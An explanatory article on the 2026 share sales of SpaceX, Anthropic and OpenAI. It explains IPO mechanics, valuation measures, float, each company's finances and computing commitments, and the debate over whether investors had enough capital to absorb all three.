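# The OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX share sales of 2026 and the competition for investor capital

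## What are the three share sales, and how does an IPO work?

In June 2026 three American developers of large AI models, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, were each planning an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. After an IPO the shares trade on an exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy and sell them. On June 1 Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, announced that it had confidentially sent draft IPO documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Four days earlier it had announced a private funding round at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed its own confidential filing on June 8. Investors had last valued it at $852 billion, in a $122 billion funding round in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a statement that Fortune (2026) printed,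 OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because it expected a leak, and that a listing "may be a while".

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was much further along. It priced its shares at $135 on Thursday, June 11, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on Friday, June 12. Some reports called Thursday the listing day, but SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives Friday as the first day of trading. The announcement gives June 15 as the closing date, when buyers pay for and receive their shares.

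Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) reached that total by adding SpaceX's expected value of about $1.8 trillion to the private valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX completed the largest IPO on record in June, and Anthropic completed a larger one in November. By early December OpenAI had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

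SpaceX is included here because it absorbed xAI, Musk's AI developer and the maker of the Grok models, with effect from February 2, 2026. xAI had bought the owner of the social network X a year earlier, so the company that went public in June combined rockets, satellite internet, a social network and an AI laboratory. The Philadelphia Inquirer put SpaceX's value at $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after the merger. The money raised in the IPO was partly for AI computing, alongside the Starship rocket and the Starlink satellites, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B*. Investors who buy SpaceX shares therefore get a stake in AI, but also in the company's other businesses.

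### From the draft filing to the first trade

An American IPO starts with the S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the SEC. It includes the prospectus, the document that investors are supposed to read before they buy. A company may first submit the S-1 as a confidential draft, so that the SEC reviews its finances before prospective investors see them, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explained in OpenAI's case. Submitting a draft does not commit the company to going public. In its notice of June 1, Anthropic gave no share count or price and said the filing gave it the option to go public after the SEC finished its review. A company that stops at this stage also avoids showing its accounts to rivals.

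If it goes ahead, the company publishes the S-1. SpaceX did so on May 20 and amended the document on June 1 and June 3, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*. The June 3 version, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), contains a preliminary prospectus with audited accounts, a long list of risks and a section on how the company will use the money. The banks' fee and the company's proceeds are left blank until after pricing, when the company fills them in in a final prospectus. The SEC reviews the company's disclosure but doesn't judge whether the shares are worth buying, and the front of SpaceX's prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities. Nobody may sell the shares or accept an offer for them until the SEC declares the registration statement effective, and SpaceX had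 to include a warning about this in its announcements.

By this time the company has hired underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale. They market the shares and collect orders, then buy the shares from the company at a small discount and resell them to investors. The marketing campaign is called the roadshow, which used to be a tour of fund managers' offices and now takes place partly by video. SpaceX opened a public website on June 4 with its roadshow presentation, an introductory film and a factsheet. It had to file screenshots of these with the regulator, in its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026).

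In most large offerings, the company gives investors a broad price range at the start of the roadshow, narrows it after the early meetings, and sets a single price at the end. Anthropic followed this custom in November. It offered its shares at $70 to $78, and Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* that it settled on $83. SpaceX skipped the range, announcing in early June that it expected to charge $135, and sold at that price. A company that skips the range learns less about what investors would pay, because they mostly just accept or decline the fixed price. If that price is too low, the company has less chance to find out before it sells.

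The underwriters record investors' answers in the order book, a running list of how many shares each investor wants and at what price. An order can set a maximum price. In Europe, SpaceX took orders from small investors at up to $162 a share, but warned in its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) that anyone who bid less than $135 should not expect to receive any. Every successful buyer paid the same price, whatever maximum they had set. Shortly before pricing, Semafor relayed a Bloomberg report that the book held orders for twice as many shares as SpaceX planned to sell, a lower ratio than in other technology IPOs but on a far larger sum. An investor who expects to receive only half of an order has a reason to ask for double, so orders for twice the shares on offer do not prove that investors were ready to put in twice the money.

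When investors order more shares than are on offer, the underwriters and the company decide how many each investor gets, which is called allocation. They usually favor large funds that seem likely to hold the shares. SpaceX had the banks set aside up to 5% of the shares for certain employees and people its executives named, and offered up to 10% to small investors in seven European countries. Anthropic reserved up to 20% for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

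Pricing comes last, usually on the evening before trading starts, and the SEC declares the registration effective at about the same time. Under US rules, a company can enlarge its offering by amending the S-1 before it takes effect. After that, it can register more shares, worth up to 20% of the planned total, with a short filing that takes effect immediately. Anthropic made one of these short filings on November 18, the day it priced its shares above its range.

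The next morning, the exchange matches the first buy and sell orders. Investors now trade with one another, so a rise in the price brings the company no cash. Michigan Public (2026) reported that SpaceX's shares closed their first day at $160.95, up 19% from the offer price of $135. The investors who had been allocated the 555.6 million shares sold in the IPO gained about $14.4 billion. Bankers defend a modest first-day rise as the reward for taking a risk on an untested share, but a company that needs every dollar for data centres may see it as money it could have raised.

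### The over-allotment option and the lock-up

The over-allotment option, or greenshoe, lets the underwriters buy extra shares from the company at the IPO price, usually up to 15% of the offering and within 30 days. SpaceX's option covered 83.3 million shares and Anthropic's covered 147 million, each exactly 15% of the offering.

Capital FM's *SpaceX IPO raised $10bn more than thought* describes the option as a way to meet excess demand and smooth the launch. It can smooth the launch because the banks sell the extra shares at the start, before they own them. In an offering of 100 shares, for example, the banks sell 115 and so owe investors 15. If the price rises, buying those 15 on the market would cost more than the IPO price, so the banks use the option to buy them from the company at the IPO price. If the price falls below the IPO price, they let the option lapse and buy the shares on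 the market for less, which helps support the price. The company raises extra money only if the banks use the option.

SpaceX and Anthropic both got the first case, and quickly. This is also why press reports give two different sums for each sale. SpaceX raised $75 billion at pricing, and about $85.7 billion by the time of SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Anthropic's $81.3 billion at pricing became $93.5 billion at closing. Comparing one company's first figure with the other's second would roughly triple the gap between them. (SpaceX's total has a small oddity: 638.9 million shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion, some $0.5 billion more than it reported. The difference may be the banks' fee, although SpaceX labels its figure gross proceeds.)

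A lock-up agreement bars insiders and early investors from selling their shares until set dates after the IPO, commonly about six months later. Without one, employees and venture funds who have waited years for cash could all sell in the first week, and new shareholders would lose money as the price fell. Because the lock-up is a contract with the underwriters, it can include exceptions. Anthropic's staff, for example, could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). When a lock-up ends, far more shares can come onto the market than were sold in the IPO, though the company raises no money from them. Investors know the dates in advance and often trade before they arrive.

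### Who receives the money

The shares sold in an IPO can come from two places. The company can create new ones, in which case it receives the buyers' money and every existing owner's percentage shrinks a little. Existing holders, such as founders, employees and venture funds, can also sell their own shares, and that money goes to them instead of the company.

All the shares SpaceX offered were new, as were nearly all of Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares on November 18. The company sold 956.4 million of them, and existing holders sold the other 23.6 million, or 2.4%. After the over-allotment option, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and the existing holders about $2 billion. Existing holders sell a much larger portion in other IPOs. Buyers have reason to check how much, because an IPO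 made up mostly of existing shares mainly lets early investors cash out rather than raising money for the company.

On the same day, Anthropic also closed a $26.0 billion private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, bought a separate class of shares at the same price of $83. Including this money brings the total to $119.5 billion. That figure shows how much cash investors put into these transactions in November, but a ranking of IPOs should exclude the private placement.

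### Two ways to value the same company

Headlines about these sales give valuations in trillions, but "valuation" can mean two different figures. Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares now outstanding. Fully diluted valuation also counts the shares that would be created if everyone with a right to new shares used it, mainly employees with stock options and investors with securities that convert into shares.

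An invented company has 100 million shares outstanding at $20 each, so its market capitalisation is $2 billion. Its employees hold options on another 20 million shares, and a lender holds a bond that it can convert into 5 million more. Fully diluted, the company has 125 million shares and is worth $2.5 billion. Both figures are valid for the same business. The larger one is better for estimating what percentage of the company a buyer will eventually own, although it is somewhat too high because employees usually have to pay the company a set price to use their options.

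The gap can be wide for AI companies that pay their staff heavily in shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing the news site Axios, put Anthropic's fully diluted valuation at about $1.5 trillion at that price, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted count too, so it is fair to compare the $1.5 trillion with May's $965 billion valuation, but less fair to compare it with the market capitalisation of a company such as Microsoft. Private valuations also have a weakness, because they apply the price that a few investors paid for one batch of shares, often with special protections attached, to every other share in the company.

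### Float, and why a small one makes a price jumpy

Even after an IPO, most of a company's shares do not trade. The float is the part the public can trade, which excludes shares that insiders hold or that a lock-up covers. It was small in the SpaceX and Anthropic sales. Reuters (2026) reported that the IPO price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares, and the company sold 639 million of them, just under 5%. The 1.13 billion shares in Anthropic's sale are about 6% of its fully diluted count. The private placement adds little to what the public can trade at first, because buyers of unregistered shares generally cannot resell them freely right away.

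A small float makes a share's price swing more because buyers have fewer sellers to deal with. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 1 million of the invented company's 100 million shares. If the float is 50 million, the fund needs one in fifty of those shares and will probably find sellers near the current price. If the float is 5 million, it needs one in five and must keep raising its bid until enough holders agree to sell. Similarly, a large holder who wants to sell will push the price down further when the float is small. A small float also makes it harder to bet against the company. Traders normally do this by borrowing shares and selling them, and with fewer shares to borrow, the price can for a while reflect mostly the opinions of people who like the company.

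On their first day of trading, November 19, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, rose as high as $114.99, and were at about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The report includes another explanation for the price swings, that people hold wildly different opinions about how profitable the company will be. The two explanations are compatible, because disagreement leads people to trade and a small float lets each order move the price further. One day of trading isn't enough to separate the two effects.

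The resulting price then applies to every share, including the great majority that nobody is trading. With 18 billion shares, each dollar on Anthropic's price adds or removes $18 billion of fully diluted valuation. The fall from $114.99 to $95 therefore cut that valuation by about $360 billion within hours, nearly four times what the company had raised. Investors had never paid in that $360 billion, and they could not have cashed it out, because trying to sell more than a small fraction of the company at $114.99 would have pushed the price down.

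### How large the sales were by earlier standards

The largest IPO before June 2026 was that of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which raised $29.4 billion in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). SpaceX raised nearly three times as much in the end, and Anthropic a little more than three times as much. SpaceX's over-allotment shares alone raised more than a third of Aramco's total.

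Aramco's record can mislead as a comparison because it was an unusual sale by a government. A broader comparison is the total raised each year in IPOs by American companies backed by venture capital, the group from which most technology IPOs come. *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could be 3 of the biggest venture-backed IPOs* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the highest yearly total was $62.1 billion, in 2021. SpaceX alone raised more than that, even before the over-allotment option, and Anthropic also exceeded it five months later. When Garfinkle wrote in March, SpaceX was reportedly aiming to raise $50 billion.

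## What does each company offer investors, and why does it need so much cash?

Anthropic sells the use of its AI models, mostly to businesses. SpaceX sells satellite internet and rocket launches, and in 2026 it also became a large supplier of rented computing power. OpenAI has a huge consumer audience, with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT every week, though most pay nothing, according to DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026). SpaceX published its accounts in May and Anthropic in October. OpenAI has not published an S-1, so investors must piece together its finances from press reports.

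### Anthropic's revenue and operating result

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relied on Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the amended S-1, puts revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. Revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

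Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If Anthropic could sustain even the lower rate for a year, its revenue would grow nearly fivefold.

In 2025 Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion, meaning that the costs of running the business exceeded revenue by that amount, before interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's financing. Computing and infrastructure alone cost $7.33 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic has since come much closer to breaking even. It made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. Over the nine months the operating loss was $1.26 billion, or about 4 cents for each dollar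 of revenue.

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. The company also publishes an adjusted operating margin that excludes the donation charge and the shares it pays to staff. That margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. Paying staff in shares costs the other owners by diluting their stakes, so the unadjusted loss matters as well as the adjusted profit.

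### Why Anthropic reported a $104 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, more than three times its revenue. Almost all of the difference between that and the $1.26 billion operating loss comes from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Under the accounting that Anthropic applied, a company restates such notes at their current value each quarter. When its shares become more valuable, so does the right to receive them, so the company records a larger debt and counts the increase as a loss. In the invented example from earlier, the lender holds a bond that converts into 5 million shares. At $20 a share, those shares are worth $100 million. If the price rises to $60, they are worth $300 million and the company reports a $200 million loss, even though its sales haven't changed and it hasn't paid out any cash.

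Anthropic's reported losses rose steeply because its valuation did. The charge on its convertible notes already made up about $34 billion of the $42 billion it lost in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that investors could disregard the first-half charge because the noteholders had in effect already become shareholders. This is mostly right, since the charge stops once the notes turn into shares and the company no longer owes the debt. The loss does reflect a transfer, because the noteholders get valuable shares at a price they agreed on when the company was worth much less. But the fully diluted share count is supposed to include those shares already, so an investor who uses that count and also deducts the $104 billion charge counts the transfer twice.

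### SpaceX: Starlink, rockets and AI

SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, an operating loss of $2.6 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion, according to Satellite Today's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Revenue rose 33% from 2024. SpaceX restated earlier periods as though it had owned xAI and X all along, so the merger with xAI does not explain the rise.

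Starlink's profit offset part of SpaceX's losses elsewhere that year. Fortune (2026) reported that the segment containing Starlink brought in $11.4 billion and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The rocket business brought in $4 billion, while SpaceX spent $3 billion developing Starship. AI and the social network brought in the remaining $3.3 billion or so. Since SpaceX as a whole lost $2.6 billion, rockets and AI must together have lost about $7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, Starlink earned $1.2 billion and both other divisions lost money, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article.

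SpaceX's revenue reached $14.6 billion in the third quarter, 161% more than a year earlier. AI brought in $7.56 billion of this, Starlink's segment $5.25 billion and rockets $1.77 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). AI revenue had nearly tripled in three months. The AI segment includes the Grok models and X, but also computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX had also bought the coding tool Cursor. The segment's growth is therefore weaker evidence of demand for SpaceX's own models than the label "AI" suggests.

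SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the quarter, including $2.37 billion from its Starlink segment. Rockets and AI together earned the remaining $0.4 billion or so, but these figures don't show whether AI alone was profitable. Net income was $4.4 billion, but more than a third of that came from outside the company's operations and may not recur.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's June statement was about its filing, so its revenue and loss figures come from the press. The Information, a technology news site, reported first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin near minus 122%. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats these figures but warns that they are unaudited. They imply an operating loss of about $7 billion for the quarter. Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on $4.7 billion of revenue in the same quarter.

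*Quick Thoughts*, by the newsletter writer technicallyfundamental, gives looser figures that are rough at best: run-rate revenue of $25 billion, a net cash outflow of about $27 billion a year, and a target of reaching profit in 2029 or 2030.

DW compared a projection of $30 billion in 2026 revenue for OpenAI with a "forecast" of $47 billion for Anthropic, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's $47 billion was its run-rate revenue in May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, it is well above the revenue earned over the previous twelve months.

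### How much investors pay for a dollar of revenue

The ratio of valuation to annualised revenue can be used to compare all three companies, including those without a profit. Annualised revenue here is one quarter's revenue times four.

Multiplying Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion by four gives $67.8 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the company's valuation at the IPO price at $1.5 trillion, or 22 times that $67.8 billion. The shares closed just above $97 on November 19 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which raises the multiple to 26.

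SpaceX had a market capitalisation of about $1.98 trillion in October, based on its share count and an estimated share price. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 13.58 billion shares outstanding on October 15. The price estimate comes from Musk's promise to give every American child one share. Gerut valued that gift at about $10.5 billion for 72 million children, which implies roughly $146 a share on October 20.

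OpenAI's only recent price is the one from its March funding round, so the table sets it against revenue from the same months.

| Company | Price and date | Valuation | Quarter's revenue | Annualised | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $83, November 18 | $1.5 trillion | $17.0bn (July to September) | $67.8bn | 22 |
| Anthropic | $97, November 19 | $1.75 trillion | $17.0bn (July to September) | $67.8bn | 26 |
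| SpaceX | about $146, October 20 | $1.98 trillion | $14.6bn (July to September) | $58.4bn | 34 |
| OpenAI | funding round, March | $852bn | $5.7bn (January to March) | $22.8bn | 37 |

These multiples are rough. SpaceX's is somewhat too low beside the others because it leaves out shares that staff could still claim through options. OpenAI's is more than half a year old, and a multiple can change a lot in a few months. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its private round in May was 51 times its annualised revenue for the first quarter and 21 times that for the second. OpenAI's multiple may have fallen a good deal since March without any change in its valuation.

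The companies may also count revenue differently. Futurum Group cautions that Anthropic records sales through cloud partners such as Amazon on a gross basis. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, gross accounting shows $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while net accounting shows $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but a company that reports gross looks cheaper relative to its revenue.

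### What growth and margins would justify the prices

A multiple of 22 or 37 makes sense only if revenue grows a lot and the company keeps a fair share of it as profit. To estimate the growth needed, suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year for five years, after which the company keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as after-tax profit and the market values it at 25 times that profit. The company would then be worth 6.25 times its revenue. The last column halves the profit margin.

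| Company | Annualised revenue | Revenue needed after five years | Growth a year, 25% margin | Growth a year, 12.5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at $83 | $67.8bn | $387bn | 42% | 63% |
| SpaceX, at $146 | $58.4bn | $511bn | 54% | 77% |
| OpenAI, at $852bn | $22.8bn | $220bn | 57% | 81% |

All three have recently grown faster than this, but from a far smaller base, and none has yet earned such margins from its operations. SpaceX came closest, with a pre-tax operating margin of 19% in the third quarter. Anthropic's was minus 3%. The calculations also exclude any shares the companies issue in the meantime, which would make the target harder to reach.

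In the summer, PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. The IPO price was more than 50% higher. The $965 billion valuation also required a gross margin of 40% to 50%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For an AI company, those costs are mainly computing. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter and calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. A fairly small change in the price of computing, or in what customers will pay for it, could therefore eliminate most of the valuation.

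### Why computing has to come before revenue

A developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, has to secure computing capacity long before customers pay for it. Someone must build data centres, connect them to power and fill them with chips. The developer must then train a model before it can sell access to it, and customers mostly pay as they use it.

A developer can commit to computing capacity early or late, and either choice is expensive if it misjudges demand. Short-term computing cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter because it had reserved too little for the demand that arrived. Anthropic can also lose money by reserving too much, because its contract with Google requires it to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less.

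Anthropic has made very large spending commitments early. Rijo found $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in the November filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, spread over about two decades. That is 13 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and calculated that Anthropic could not cancel some $441 billion of that, or 70%. The September draft covered fewer commitments, with $518 billion due over a decade. That averages $52 billion a year, seven times what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

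Against these commitments, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised about $118 billion more before fees, with $91.6 billion from its own share of the completed IPO and $26.0 billion from the private placement. Together these sums would cover roughly 30% of the commitments, and future customers have to pay for the rest. The cash lets Anthropic keep paying its suppliers if revenue arrives late, and presumably helps persuade them to build for it at all.

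SpaceX needs cash sooner because it builds data centres itself. Its capital spending, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and satellites, was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, well above its revenue. Bret Johnsen, its finance chief, told analysts to expect $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). SpaceX held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, not counting marketable securities. Gerut cites analysts who expect capital spending of about $70 billion in 2026 and $197.4 billion in 2028, with debt climbing to $350 billion by 2029. The $85.7 billion from the IPO would pay for little more than one year of building.

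At its reported cash shortfall of $27 billion a year, OpenAI would use up the $122 billion from its March round in about four and a half years. This assumes that the whole sum arrives in cash and that the shortfall stays the same, neither of which is certain.

SpaceX said its share sale would fund AI computing, Starship and Starlink. Oreskovic describes the purpose of Anthropic's sale as keeping up in the AI race and investing in the computing that trains its models. OpenAI has not yet set terms for a public offering, but DW expected both it and Anthropic to spend IPO proceeds on the race to build superintelligent AI.

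### The bullish and the sceptical reading

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's finances are strong because it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, and capital spending used only $482 million of that. Tully is wary of the valuation but was struck by how much more revenue Anthropic was getting from its computing. Revenue per dollar of infrastructure cost rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Margins should improve again if cheaper long-term capacity now replaces short-term capacity.

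Anthropic's cash flow looks so healthy partly because other companies have paid for the data centres, so a sceptic could accept all these figures and still worry. Anthropic will face those bills too. It has started to buy chips for some sites itself, and Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost. It also pays some of its chip rent on credit, through $42 billion of notes tied to the chip designer Broadcom. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

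The more serious worry is that Anthropic's customers can leave while the company remains bound by its own commitments. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and two of them supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. By September 2026, some 11,900 customers were each bringing in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier, which should make the loss of any one of them less dangerous. But a price war would still hit all of Anthropic's sales at once. Price cuts and discounts already reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown so far.

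SpaceX's Starlink business nearly doubled its operating profit in a year, and the company's AI revenue for the quarter was about $1 billion more than analysts had expected. But Starlink added 1.6 million consumer subscribers, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had predicted, and part of the AI revenue is rent from other AI developers. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts more easily than most of its other contracts, Dina reported. If demand for AI disappointed, SpaceX could lose tenants just as its own construction spending peaked. The research firm Morningstar put SpaceX's fair value at about $780 billion around the time of the IPO, according to technicallyfundamental, less than half the valuation investors paid.

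The disagreement about OpenAI is mostly over ChatGPT's free users. Optimists see hundreds of millions of people who might one day pay, or whom advertisers might pay to reach. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told DW that earning money from a free audience is harder than selling to businesses, and that Anthropic had better numbers than OpenAI after raising less capital.

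## Is there enough investor money for all three?

On June 14, two days after SpaceX's shares began trading, The Week's *OpenAI* (2026) reported lingering doubts about whether there was enough investor money. It quoted Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times, who thought it an open question whether investors had the capacity for three giant IPOs in quick succession. A few days earlier, Mitchell Green, who runs the technology investor Lead Edge Capital, had told Semafor that "one has to wonder where that $75 billion is going to come from". The chief executive of Databricks, a data company worth $134 billion, called 2026 "a terrible year to go public". The Economist's *Can the stockmarket swallow Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI?* (2026), published on June 1, expected the American market to absorb all three but to have some trouble over the following years.

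Some people worried that the companies might not find enough buyers. By early December that looked much less likely, because SpaceX and Anthropic had sold $179 billion of shares in their IPOs, close to what bankers had expected from all three companies together. Others worried that buyers would sell other investments to pay for the new shares, lowering prices elsewhere. That is harder to rule out, and more shares are still to come.

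### The case for a shortage

In June the three companies were expected to raise more than $200 billion between them, according to a Goldman Sachs projection cited in *The €3trn question* (Mealha, 2026). Goldman had previously forecast about $160 billion for all American IPOs in 2026. American IPOs raised about $469 billion from 2016 to 2025, an average of $47 billion a year, so the three companies were seeking more than four average years' worth of money within months.

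Investors also have finite risk budgets, portfolio capacity and attention at any one time, as the investment adviser Cambridge Associates pointed out in *Do Mega-IPOs … Mark a Changing Relationship Between Public and Private Markets?* Suppose a fund may keep at most 30% of its assets in technology shares and has already reached that limit. To buy SpaceX, it has to sell some other technology stock, however much cash its clients have in the bank.

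Other companies wanted money at the same time. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion in early June, more than SpaceX did at pricing, and Meta was considering a share sale of its own, according to The Week. For years, the big technology companies had instead used spare cash to buy back their own shares, while workers kept putting retirement savings into the market. With more money going into fewer shares, prices rose. The Economist reported that these companies were now slowing or stopping their buybacks to pay for AI. This may matter more than the IPOs themselves, since cancelling $200 billion of buybacks leaves investors holding as many extra shares as issuing $200 billion of new ones.

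The companies will also seek more money from investors after their IPOs. Quartz reported that OpenAI plans to spend $600 billion on chips and data centres over five years. A $60 billion IPO would cover about six months of that spending.

The Economist warned that surges of IPOs came shortly before the market slumps of the early 2000s, 2008 and 2022. But companies choose when to sell shares, and Chester Spatt, a former chief economist of the SEC, told Quartz that they go public when their owners think valuations are strong and expect plenty of demand. IPOs would therefore cluster near market peaks even if they did nothing to cause them.

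### Tunguz's table, with later prices

The best-known version of the shortage argument is a table that the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz published in February. He noted that large technology companies had usually sold 15% to 25% of their shares when they went public. Facebook and Alibaba sold 15%, and Google 19%. He multiplied the expected values of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX by 15% and calculated that the three would have needed $432 billion in total, almost as much as all American IPOs had raised in ten years.

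The valuations have since gone up a lot, especially Anthropic's. OpenAI reportedly raised money in a private round in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

| Company | Value in February | 15% of that | Later value | 15% of that | Sold in the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $1.5tn | $225bn | $1.77tn (June 11) | $265.5bn | $85.7bn |
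| OpenAI | $1.0tn | $150bn | $1.25tn (November) | $187.5bn | none yet |
| Anthropic | $380bn | $57bn | $1.5tn (November 18) | $225bn | $93.5bn |
| Total | $2.9tn | $432bn | $4.5tn | $678bn | $179bn |

At the later prices, a normal 15% float would have required $678 billion, and a 20% float $904 billion. (Anthropic's $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted figure. Counting only the shares it has issued, the company was worth about $1.09 trillion at the IPO price, and the $678 billion falls to about $616 billion.)

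Tunguz didn't expect any of the companies to raise such sums. He thought companies this large couldn't sell a standard float and would start with 3% to 8%. SpaceX sold just under 5% of its shares. Lee (2026) calculates in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, a Korean guide to the listing, that Anthropic sold about 6% of its fully diluted shares, or 8.6% of its issued shares. Tunguz's table also assumed that all three would sell within a single quarter, but SpaceX and Anthropic sold five months apart and OpenAI has moved to 2027.

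A small float postpones much of the supply of shares. For SpaceX and Anthropic to reach a 15% float, the public would have to buy about $311 billion more in shares from existing shareholders at the IPO prices. Most of those shares would come from insiders as their lock-ups end.

SpaceX staggered the dates on which existing shareholders could sell. Elon Musk, who owns about half of the shares that SpaceX did not sell, and some large investors cannot sell any shares for 366 days after the IPO. According to The Economist, most other holders could sell 20% of their stakes after SpaceX's first quarterly report, and another 10% if the shares were then trading at $175.50 or more, at least 30% above the IPO price. That condition allows the extra sales when demand is strong, which should soften their effect on the price.

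Anthropic's first release is on December 15, when holders may sell up to 303 million shares, according to Lee. At the December 2 closing price of $111.78, those shares were worth about $34 billion, more than a third of what the IPO raised. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that oversupply could hold down the share price for a year. Holders do not have to sell, though, and Musk has a reason not to, because most of his shares carry extra votes that keep him in control of SpaceX.

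### The case for plenty

Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who has studied IPOs for four decades, told Quartz before the SpaceX sale that even the largest IPO in history would be "a little blip in terms of U.S. capital markets". Quartz put the value of the American stock market at roughly $60 trillion, with about $1 trillion of buybacks a year and around $100 billion of shares traded each day.

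The $200 billion looks small against those figures. It is a third of one percent of the market and a fifth of a year's buybacks. Other sources put the market higher, at $75.6 trillion or $79 trillion depending on which companies they count, so the share would be even smaller. Daily trading is a weaker comparison than buybacks, because a trader who buys Apple shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon adds to turnover without holding any more shares by evening. Buybacks give investors cash and leave them with fewer shares to hold. Ritter called the three IPOs "just recycling a small fraction of the cash that's being handed out to investors".

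Despite its remarks about finite risk budgets, Cambridge Associates also expected the market to absorb the three listings, although they might temporarily push smaller offerings aside. It cited Goldman's estimate that all American share issues in 2026, including IPOs, would total about $600 billion, less than 1% of the market's value. Citi, one of the banks working on SpaceX's sale, agreed that the market could cope.

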